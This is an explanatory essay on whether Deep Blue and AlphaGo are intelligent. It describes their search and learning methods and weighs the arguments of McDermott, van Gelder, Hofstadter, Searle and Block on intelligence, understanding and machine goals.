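# Are Deep Blue and AlphaGo intelligent? Skill, self-maintenance and goals of one's own

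## How Deep Blue and AlphaGo choose their moves

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. Each beat one of the best human players of its game in a public match. Both are narrow systems, which means their makers built or trained them to do one kind of task.

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won his first match against Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. IBM then doubled the machine's speed, and Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under tournament conditions. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. Plaat (2020) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that experts had thought even grandmaster-level Go was at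 least ten years away.

In both matches, onlookers found it hard to believe that a machine had chosen the 37th move of the second game. In 1997 Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov thought this too sophisticated for a computer and suggested that a human player had stepped in, which IBM denied. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move that, according to Lyre (2019) in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, went against a very old piece of Go wisdom. The move confused Lee and soon proved crucial to AlphaGo's win. But such astonishment is weak evidence about what goes on inside a machine. In the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov reportedly took Deep Blue's pointless-looking 44th move for a sign of superior intelligence. By later accounts, a bug had left the program without a preferred move, so it had played a random legal one.

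The matches raise three separate questions. Is the machine intelligent? Does it understand what it is doing, so that a bishop is more to it than a pattern in a circuit? And is winning the machine's own goal, or only the goal of the people who made it? Answering yes to one does not settle the others. A machine could play very intelligently without knowing that it was playing a game, or understand the game perfectly while pursuing a goal that someone else had chosen. The answers to all three questions depend partly on how the machines choose their moves.

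### Deep Blue: search and a hand-built evaluation

In principle, a computer could play chess or Go perfectly by following every line of play to its end, but both games have too many lines for any computer to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives the number of possible move sequences as about bᵈ, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, which gives roughly 10¹²³ sequences. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰.

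A program therefore has to stop looking ahead at some point and judge the position it has reached. Chess programs do this with two parts. Game-tree search works out possible moves, the replies to them and further moves, to compare where they lead. An evaluation function then gives the position at the end of each line a number for how good it is for one side. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue uses it. Plaat, who worked on such programs for his thesis, remembers seeing these two parts find good moves by themselves and wondering whether intelligence could be so simple.

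A small example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that the machine has two moves, A and B. After A the opponent has two replies, and the evaluation function scores the resulting positions at +3 and −5, where positive numbers favour the machine. After B the two replies lead to +1 and 0. The best result on offer lies behind move A, but the opponent picks the reply and will pick the one worth −5. So A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. The name for this rule is minimax, because the program takes the maximum over its own moves of the minimum over the opponent's replies:

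value of a position = max over own moves ( min over replies ( score ) )

In a deeper tree, the program works back from the positions at the bottom to the one on the board, taking the highest number at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's.

Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has already examined B, which guarantees at least 0. If it then finds the reply to A worth −5, A can be worth no more than −5, whatever the other reply is worth, so the program drops A without scoring the rest. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, skips only work that could not have changed the answer. It saves the most work when the program examines strong moves early, so chess programmers put a lot of effort into the order in which a program tries its moves.

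The quality of the search depends on the scores at the bottom of the tree. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual form of the evaluation function in strong chess programs, among which it includes Deep Blue. The program measures features of the position, such as material, pawn structure, piece mobility and king safety, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. With invented numbers, an extra pawn might count +1.0, an exposed king −0.4 and an active bishop +0.1, for a total of +0.7. This sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side has captured and the other has yet to recapture, so these programs first play out the pending captures in a short extra search and score the quiet position that results.

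Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position. The team took some from chess books and added others to cover weaknesses in earlier programs. The function was largely hand-built. People decided what it should measure, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped to tune it before the rematch, but the designers set many of the weights by analysing thousands of master games.

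Deep Blue's speed came from special hardware. The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chess chips, 16 per processor. Each chip contained circuits that generated legal moves, evaluated positions and controlled an alpha–beta search, so the machine could examine many branches of the tree at once. Popular accounts usually put its total speed at 200 million positions a second, while Lyre gives an average of more than 100 million. The program typically searched six to eight moves deep, and in some positions it followed a line for twenty moves or more.

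Deep Blue hardly needed to search during parts of the game. Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. When those prepared lines ran out, an "extended book" summarizing 700,000 grandmaster games guided its choice of move. For endgames, it had tables covering every position with five or fewer pieces and many with six. In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and drew on the extended book for the next ones. Neither book covered the game after move 19, so Deep Blue had to calculate its famous bishop move.

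Deep Blue's designers attribute its success to selective search and human chess knowledge as well as computing power. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the single-chip search engine, the massively parallel system, the emphasis on search extensions (following some lines much further than others), the complex evaluation function and the use of a database of grandmaster games. Lyre attributes the success essentially to "brute computational power", which covers only the first two. His claim that Deep Blue did not learn is better supported. Its team changed the program between games, but playing a game did not itself change anything in the system.

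### AlphaGo: learned judgement inside a search

This design had never worked well for Go, because the game tree is far wider than in chess and nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go positions. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006. It samples only some lines of play, and it judges a position by playing rollouts, which are fast, partly random games from that position to the end, and counting who wins. Plaat explains that skipping moves upset researchers used to minimax, where a program has to try every move because a strong attack may begin with a harmless-looking one. Monte Carlo tree search brought Go programs up to strong amateur level, where progress stalled.

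DeepMind kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network, which are large functions that a training procedure adjusts using examples. A policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability, with higher probabilities for more promising moves. A value network estimates who is likely to win from a given position. The system that Silver and colleagues describe beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and the version that played Lee Sedol five months later used a similar approach.

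The team first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted 57.0% of the moves correctly, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much cruder network for the rollouts. It predicted only 24.2% of the expert moves, but it took two millionths of a second to choose a move, compared with three thousandths for the larger network.

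The next stage was self-play, training in which a program learns from games against itself. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. At the end of each game it received a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and for every move before the end the reward was zero. For each move a that the network had made in a position s, the training procedure then changed the network's weights according to the rule

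change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a | s)

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network had given to the move and z is the final result, +1 or −1. The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the weights so that the move becomes more probable. After a win, then, every move that the network had played becomes a little more likely in similar positions, and after a loss a little less likely. A single game says very little about which of its moves were good. Over a great many games, moves that tend to occur in wins gain ground. The resulting network beat its purely imitative predecessor in more than 80% of games. Without any search it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

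The team trained the value network last. At first they used complete human games, and the network memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Positions from one game are very similar and share one result, so the network could do well on the training games without learning much about Go. The team then had the policy network play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. After training on these, the value network's error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Its output is the expected result of the game, a number between −1 and +1. If w is the chance of winning, the output is 2w − 1, so 0 means an even game and 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. "Value" here means only this forecast, not a judgement that winning is worth anything.

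During a game AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search. For each move from each position in the tree it stores three numbers. Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. N is the number of those simulations, usually known as visits. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move at the start. Every simulation begins at the position on the board and walks down the tree, and at each step it takes the move with the highest score on the formula

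Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant the designers set to control how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely visited, so it shrinks as N grows.

Suppose c is 1 and ΣN is 100, so the square root is 10. Move A has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.40 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.55 + 0.40 × 10/81, or about 0.60. Move B has a Q of 0.50 and a P of only 0.10 from the policy network, but it has had just 4 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 0.10 × 10/5 = 0.70. Leaving aside the other moves, which account for the remaining 16 visits, the search explores B next. If six more visits leave B's Q at 0.50, its bonus drops to about 0.09 and A is ahead again.

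At the end of the walk, the program adds a new position to the tree and evaluates it both with the value network and with a fast rollout, which plays the game to the end to find a winner. AlphaGo averages the two results with equal weight, which beat either method alone in the team's tests. It then uses the average to update Q and N for every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest Q, since a high average over a few simulations may be luck.

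The formula also suggests how a program trained on human games can choose a move that hardly any human would play. A move that humans rarely play has a low P, so the search visits it only a few times at first. If those visits lead to good positions, its Q rises and the search visits it more often, until P hardly matters. AlphaGo may well have chosen its 37th move against Lee this way.

The network trained only to predict human moves worked better for the P in the formula than the stronger network from self-play. Silver and colleagues suppose that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the network to favour the single best one. The value network, however, made better forecasts when it was trained on self-play. AlphaGo therefore largely imitated people in choosing which moves to consider, but learned to evaluate positions from games that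 no human had played. Some of its evaluations persuaded strong players. In an informal game, Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo had predicted, but he preferred it in his commentary afterwards.

All this judgement takes a lot of computation, and AlphaGo looked at only about 60,000 positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue had. Silver and colleagues say that it made up for this by choosing positions more intelligently and evaluating them more precisely, in a way "perhaps closer to how humans play". The "perhaps" is needed because a human professional does not examine tens of thousands of positions a second.

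### What the later systems did without

Over the next three years, DeepMind built systems that were given less to start with. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, was given the rules of Go but no human games. It began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Lyre reports that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero was as strong as the version that had beaten Lee, and that it went on to beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

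AlphaZero, later the same year, was no longer tied to a single game. The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It used one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the expected result v, and training reduced the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the forecast v towards the actual result z. In the second, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that move a received, and the term pulls the network's own probabilities towards those shares. The network thus learns to suggest at once the moves that the search had reached only after many simulations, and the next round of searching starts from a better network. In chess AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program of the Deep Blue type, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version did not lose one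 of 100 games against it. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The generality belongs to the algorithm, however. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so the network that plays shogi cannot play chess.

AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game, because its search has to compute the position that follows each move. MuZero, the system in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model to use in place of the rules. It turns the board, or the screen of an Atari video game, into an internal state and learns to predict the next state after each move, along with the other information its planning uses. It searches through these predictions instead of real positions, and it matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go.

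### Where the aim of winning sits

Each machine still plays to win after these steps, and we can point to where people built that aim into it.

Deep Blue's designers wrote the goal of winning into the program. At the machine's turns, the search takes the highest score, and the scores come from an evaluation function they built so that higher means closer to winning. They also wrote in most of the intermediate aims. Winning is the machine's final goal, the thing its play is ultimately for. A safe king or a sound pawn structure is an instrumental goal, good only because it helps to win. The evaluation function lists these instrumental goals and gives each a weight. If the sign of the total were reversed, the same chips running the same search would look for the most reliable way to lose.

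AlphaGo's aim is harder to find than Deep Blue's because it changed during training. Training rewarded the first policy network only for predicting human moves, not for winning. Self-play then adjusted it, in the words of Silver and colleagues, "towards the correct goal of winning games". The goal was correct in the sense that the designers intended it, and they expressed it as a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody told the program that corners are useful or that a group of stones needs room to live. Any instrumental goals it has came from training on that reward and are stored in millions of weights, where engineers cannot read them as they can read Deep Blue's list. Part of the aim is still written in plain code, which applies the rules of Go in every rollout during a real game to determine who has won.

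The definition of the reward affects how the machine plays. AlphaGo gets the same +1 for winning by half a point as for winning by a large margin, so its training doesn't favour bigger wins. It won its first formal game against Fan Hui by two and a half points. When the team moved on to chess, where draws are common, they set the value of a draw at 0, halfway between a loss and a win, and AlphaZero learned to maximise the expected result instead of the chance of winning. A different value would have made it more or less likely to accept a draw.

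MuZero learns a model of how its games unfold, but it still learns from the results the game returns, and people decided which results count as good. Lyre is impressed by how much these systems learn unaided, but considers the fixed target function a clear limitation of AlphaZero. The search in each machine compares moves, and training, in the machines that have it, compares settings of the weights by the reward they bring. None of the machines compares winning with another goal it might pursue at any step.

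## The view that playing well is already a kind of intelligence

*How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), an essay written for the New York Times days after the rematch, rejects a common argument against the machine's intelligence. Many people who learned how Deep Blue chose its moves said it was not intelligent because it did not understand chess positions and only searched "blindly" through millions of lines. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but he thought blind search was the wrong reason for saying so.

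### McDermott's argument from blind parts

The critics assume, without saying so, that intelligent behaviour can only come from steps that are themselves intelligent. McDermott rejects this because an explanation of intelligence that isn't empty must end in unintelligent parts. Suppose someone explains a grandmaster's skill by saying that a part of her brain recognises good moves. That part would have to be intelligent, so we would need to explain it in turn, and so on until we reached parts simple enough to work without intelligence. The brain presumably works this way, with billions of neurons carrying out tiny operations that show no intelligence in isolation.

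If that is right, a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind as Deep Blue to anyone who followed its computations one at a time, so we can't tell from the blindness of the steps whether a machine is intelligent. The same is true of AlphaGo, whose networks consist of multiplications and additions, none of which is individually about Go.

The critics also said that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second. "How do you know?" McDermott asks. People are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds, so grandmasters could be doing this without being aware of it. He doubts that they search as Deep Blue does, but he claims that their method, whatever it is, would seem equally blind if someone wrote it out as a program. Suppose that most of their skill lies in comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. We call it insight when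 the right one "just occurs to them", but we stop being impressed when a computer gets the same result by laboriously checking all 10,000, because we can see how it works.

His other example is speech recognition. Many systems of the time used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. A person's feeling that words simply sound familiar doesn't show that he recognises them in another way, because it doesn't tell him what his synapses are doing. A hidden Markov model might describe that activity fairly well. The *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, an early account of AI research, similarly observes that people's descriptions of their own mental processes rarely agree with one another or with how they perform.

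In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes the argument further. He argues that saying Kasparov used intuition only means that Kasparov did not know how the move came to him. He also describes Kasparov's brain as a massively parallel search engine with excellent ways of skipping unpromising lines. That description goes beyond the evidence, because if nobody knows how Kasparov's brain finds moves, nobody knows that it works as Deep Blue does. Dennett admits that he may seem to beg the question, but replies that no one has ever spelled out a non-computational way of doing the work. McDermott's version is safer because it holds even if the two methods have nothing in common.

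In his best-known comparison, he again allows that the same thing can be done by different means. He writes that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

His two verdicts on Deep Blue are hard to reconcile. Early in the essay he writes, "Deep Blue is unintelligent because it is so narrow." It can win a game but cannot recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards, and he takes breadth to be the essence of intelligence. Near the end he proposes that we call it "a 'little bit' intelligent", since it knows a tremendous amount about an incredibly narrow area. The statements are compatible if intelligence comes in degrees and "unintelligent" means "not intelligent enough to deserve the word", but they contradict each other if being narrow means having no intelligence at all. He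 does not say outright which he means. How much breadth matters and how to measure it are also disputed.

### Van Gelder's argument from what a player can ignore

In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) gives Deep Blue more credit. He was writing against both the alarmists, who saw it as the first of an army of superhuman minds, and the deflationists, who saw it as an overgrown cash register. He notes that IBM was among the deflationists, because no company wants to be known for humiliating mankind.

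Van Gelder's argument starts from the size of the game tree. With about 35 legal moves in each position, four moves by each side already make 35⁸ sequences, or more than two trillion. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed about three hours to go through them all, and more than 500 years for six moves by each side. Since no machine can look at everything, van Gelder thinks good chess depends on being able to ignore nearly all the sequences and attend to the few with some promise. Programs do this with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. When looking for checkmate, for example, it helps to start with the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. Such rules distil a great deal of experience of the game. Deep Blue had them, so in his view it had real chess knowledge and used it to choose intelligently.

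Much of this ignoring requires no knowledge of chess, however. Alpha–beta pruning works for any game of this kind, and if a program always tried the best move first, pruning alone would cut the 500 years to about twenty seconds. But the program has to estimate which move is best, and its estimates are good only if its makers have given it good rules for ordering moves. So the program does use the kind of knowledge van Gelder has in mind, but it also relies on a purely logical shortcut and great speed.

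By van Gelder's own figures, Kasparov considered at most a few hundred sequences before a move, while Deep Blue considered billions. If intelligence in chess is knowing what to ignore, Deep Blue had far less of it than Kasparov, even though it beat him. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a pioneer of AI, accepted a similar view in a New York Times report of February 1996, reprinted as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it could recognise and discard useless possibilities. He also said that he had been wrong to expect selectivity, rather than brute force, to bring computers level with people. On his account, Deep Blue and Kasparov both combined selectivity with brute force, but in different proportions.

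AlphaGo suits the argument better than Deep Blue, because its policy network had learned which moves were hardly worth considering, so it examined far fewer positions. AlphaGo's successors are evidence against another of van Gelder's claims. He thought that Deep Blue's intelligence was largely human intelligence, which scientists had extracted and rebuilt in hardware, and that machines would gain other abilities in the same way. But AlphaGo Zero learned which moves to ignore without using any human games.

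Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questions in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* whether Deep Blue had any chess knowledge. He wrote after the 1996 match that the program "knows astonishingly little about chess". It could not state what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Yet it never moved a bishop to the wrong colour square, and it was very good at giving checkmate. These facts were built into how it played, in a form it could use only to choose moves. Van Gelder and McDermott count that as knowledge, but Davis does not. His examples bear more directly on whether Deep Blue understood chess than on whether it played intelligently.

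Van Gelder explains the narrowness by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Formal intelligence is needed in domains like chess, where every position and move is well defined and nothing outside the board matters. Common sense is needed where there is no simple way to list the options or set limits on what might be relevant. His example is answering someone who asks how you are doing. A good answer depends on who is asking, in what tone, where and when, and he invites the reader to try writing a complete set of rules for it. He counts both as intelligence because both involve working out what to do to achieve your goals in some domain. This definition assumes that there are goals without specifying whose they are.

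On van Gelder's view, Deep Blue has a significant measure of intelligence in one formal domain and none in any other. This differs less from McDermott's verdict than it seems. They agree about what the machine can do but disagree about whether an ability confined to one game counts as intelligence. Van Gelder also thought that chess had proved to be the easy problem and that common sense "may well take centuries". His classic case of common sense was conversation, and machines that can hold an ordinary conversation arrived within about 25 years. His distinction may still be sound, but he badly overestimated how long the harder problem would take.

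### The AI effect and Hofstadter's change of mind

AI researchers have long complained that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They call this the AI effect. Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said, "That's not thinking". Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) gives handwriting recognition as an example and quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical."

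Alan Turing had described the psychology behind this in a 1948 report, which Proudfoot quotes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. He wrote that when we can explain and predict what a thing does, we feel little temptation to see intelligence in it. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules. Turing had tried something similar with chess. One person worked through a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper, and a weak player playing against it could find it hard to tell whether his opponent was this "paper machine" or another human being.

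Some critics accept the description and see nothing wrong with it. Mark Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, says that explaining the magic reveals that it was technology all along. He adds that the computer "does not play chess at all", because chess evolved as a test of human strengths and weaknesses, such as concentration, memory and the ability to sit still for hours. He is wrong to say that Deep Blue analysed every position from scratch, since it played its openings from a prepared book. The argument about blind parts also counts against his first point, because nobody would conclude from a complete explanation of Kasparov's brain that he had never been intelligent.

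Still, a person who changes his mind about a task may have learned something about it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is the clearest example. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game of its first match with Kasparov. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called a pawn sacrifice in that game his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Hofstadter drew the opposite lesson, telling the New York Times in a report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said you can bypass deep thinking in chess, the way you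 can fly without flapping your wings.

Hofstadter had used McDermott's image a year earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. McDermott compares flying to thinking and flapping to the human way of thinking, while Hofstadter compares flying to playing chess and flapping to thinking itself. The comparison cannot settle their disagreement because each man has already decided whether thinking is the achievement or one of the means to it.

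Three claims cannot all be true: that championship chess requires thought, that Deep Blue plays championship chess, and that Deep Blue does not think. Simon and van Gelder reject the third, Halpern rejects the second, and Hofstadter rejects the first. The result of a match cannot show which claim is false. Anyone who agrees with Hofstadter needs some reason other than the chess for saying that Deep Blue does not think.

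Hofstadter had such a reason before Deep Blue existed. As Davis reads him, real intelligence requires the ability to step outside a task and look at it from a higher level. Davis believes that Kasparov used this ability to find the machine's weaknesses and win the 1996 match. Kasparov lost in 1997, but Davis had already argued that a reasoner who can abstract remains far more creative and adaptable even if it loses at chess. Hofstadter had published a definite hypothesis, that championship chess needs general intelligence, and Deep Blue refuted it. He was right to give it up, and it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the goalposts.

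The complaint is stronger against what he said next in the same interview. He put music and literature above chess because they need a soul, and said it would be terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level. He did not say whether he would then credit the computer with a soul or decide that art doesn't need one. Another expert in the report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go.

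### What separates Deep Blue from a calculator

McDermott's argument removes one reason for denying that Deep Blue is intelligent, but gives no reason for saying that it is. Even if everything intelligent is made of unintelligent parts, so are many things that are not intelligent, such as the pocket calculator to which the philosopher John Searle likened Deep Blue in 1996.

The positive case needs another premise, and McDermott supplies one when he discusses the 10,000 positions. He says that if a grandmaster's unconscious comparisons yield intelligent results, then a program that gets essentially the same results by explicit steps is intelligent too. Intelligence then depends only on results, however they are produced. The argument about blind parts doesn't support that premise. By this standard, a calculator would be intelligent, since it gets the same results as a person doing long division.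 So would a giant table listing a good move for every position, an example philosophers have used against judging minds by their output.

Simon and van Gelder can distinguish a chess program from a calculator. Long division follows a fixed procedure that leads straight to the answer, so a calculator never has to choose which possibilities to examine. A chess program has far more possibilities than it can examine, and it plays well only if it examines the right ones. This is a reason to credit Deep Blue with something a calculator lacks, and AlphaGo with more of it.

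But much simpler programs also pass this test. A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to avoid exploring most of the map. Packt's *Always one step ahead* uses it to illustrate the AI effect, since it was a novel AI technique in the 1960s and is now just a common algorithm. If selective search is enough for a little intelligence, then a route planner that uses A* has a little. Someone who thinks that intelligence comes in degrees can accept this and place the route planner well below Deep Blue, and Deep Blue well below a person. Those who find the conclusion absurd will want a further condition for intelligence. In either case, the driver chooses the destination, and finding a good route there does not make reaching it the route planner's own goal.

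## The view that the machines only compute

Many people accepted that Deep Blue had played winning chess but denied that it had thought. An essayist in the Washington Examiner wrote that computers do not reason or think: "They simply calculate." The essayist calculated that Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second and three minutes a move, weighed 36 billion outcomes per move. McDermott answered this version of the objection with his point about blind parts. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have better arguments. Searle argues that running a program is never enough for understanding, and Block argues that a machine could behave perfectly intelligently without having any intelligence.

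### Searle's Chinese room and chess room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though this was not in the story.

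Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call the symbols they pass in "stories" and "questions", and they cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese, though he understands the questions they ask him in English and answers them equally well. He has the whole program in the Chinese case, so Searle concludes that having a program isn't enough for understanding.

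In 1999 Searle adapted his Chinese room story to Deep Blue in *I Married a Computer*, a review for The New York Review of Books of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A man who does not know how to play chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a chessboard. He looks up in a book what to do and passes back more symbols he does not understand, which the people outside read as moves. If the programmers have written the book well, he wins. The people outside say that he must understand chess because he plays so well, but Searle says they are completely wrong. If running the chess program does not make the man understand chess, Searle argues, then it does not make any other computer understand chess if that computer has nothing else to go on.

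Kasparov, by contrast, was consciously looking at a board, trying to find a move, planning a strategy and no doubt thinking about earlier matches and what a defeat would mean. "Kasparov was, quite literally, playing chess," Searle writes, and nothing remotely like this happened inside Deep Blue, which manipulated symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves. Searle concludes that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

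AlphaGo's neural networks would not have changed Searle's mind. When Kurzweil pointed out that some machines imitate networks of brain cells instead of manipulating symbols, Searle replied that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. So the man in the room could also do AlphaGo's computations, given a book with millions of weights to multiply and add. He could even train the networks, by adjusting the weights after every win or loss, without ever learning that Go exists.

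Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts the brain as a machine. He allows that an artificial system with a different chemistry might also understand things if it had the brain's power to produce understanding, though he says we have very little idea how the brain does it. He argues only against the idea that the right program is enough for understanding, whatever is running it.

### Original and derived intentionality

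Searle thinks the machines lack what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. The term has no special connection with intending. Kasparov's thought that his bishop was in danger was about a bishop. The printed word "bishop" is also about bishops, but only because people who read English take it that way. Philosophers call the word's intentionality derived and the thought's original.

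On Searle's view, everything in Deep Blue has only the meaning that people give it, as a word does. He wrote in 1980 that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, he argued, because our tools are extensions of our purposes. If he is right, Deep Blue's aim of winning is derived in the same way, since the score it maximises is about winning only because its designers read it that way.

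In the 1999 review he fits this into a wider distinction between features that depend on observers and features that don't. A banknote has its chemical composition whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle says that "intelligent" can describe either kind of feature. In the sense that depends on observers, he is happy to call a chess machine more intelligent than Kasparov, because it gets better results. In the other sense he denies that a machine like Deep Blue has any intelligence, because he thinks nothing mental goes on in it. He gives no separate argument that it lacks intelligence as van Gelder defines it, which is working out how to achieve goals in some domain.

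Searle also exaggerates how freely observers can interpret the machine. He says that as far as Deep Blue is concerned, its symbols might stand for baseball plays, dance steps or nothing at all. In a much simpler game, two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9 that nobody has picked yet, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are written in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. The game therefore has the same structure as noughts and crosses, and a program that plays one also plays the other. Searle is right to the extent that nothing in the program settles which of the two it is playing. But baseball, like almost everything else, lacks the structure that would let us read the program's symbols as being about it.

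### The systems reply

The most common answer to Searle is the "systems reply". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on this view, the story encourages us to focus on the man, but he is only part of a larger system that does understand. That system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Kurzweil used the reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1999, writing, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." He argued that the man only does the job of a central processor, while the understanding is spread over the program and the billions of notes that the man would have to make.

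Searle already answers this in the 1980 paper by letting the man memorise all the rules and do the calculations in his head, so that he can leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. He still understands no Chinese, so the system doesn't either. Someone might object that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike, because in English the man knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands things.

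Each side takes something for granted. The systems reply assumes that a process with the right organisation understands, whatever carries it out. Searle denies this and complains, with some justification, that the reply gives no independent reason to believe it.

His own answer rests on the doubtful assumption that if something inside the man understood, the man would understand too. Suppose the man has memorised Deep Blue's program, and someone asks him whether the white queen is in danger. He has no idea what the question means. Yet the numbers in his head include a record that changes when an enemy piece attacks the queen, and because of that change, the next symbol he hands over moves the queen to safety. The process might still understand nothing, but his ignorance is poor evidence either way, because the process keeps track of something he knows nothing about.

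The story also leaves out how much work the man would have to do. If he examined one position a minute, day and night, he would need about 380 years to examine as many as Deep Blue did in one second, and more than 68,000 years for a three-minute move. Kurzweil made a similar point about the Chinese room, that the observers would be long dead before the man finished. Searle replied that he never supposed a man could really do it, and that even billions of symbol manipulations do not produce meaning. Perhaps they don't, but Searle wanted the story to make this obvious, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a calculation that takes 68,000 years.

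Another reply is to give the computer a body, which for Deep Blue would mean a camera to see the pieces and an arm to move them. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and that he would work the arm without knowing it. He also points out that those who make this reply concede that manipulating symbols is not enough, because they add causal connections with the outside world. Lyre finds Searle's answer strange, since Searle still looks for the understanding in a little man inside the robot.

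### Block's table of answers

If Searle is right, no program could make a machine understand, however cleverly it worked. Block's argument, by contrast, depends on how the machine works. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side always makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. A machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. The machine can keep up its side of any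 conversation for the whole hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

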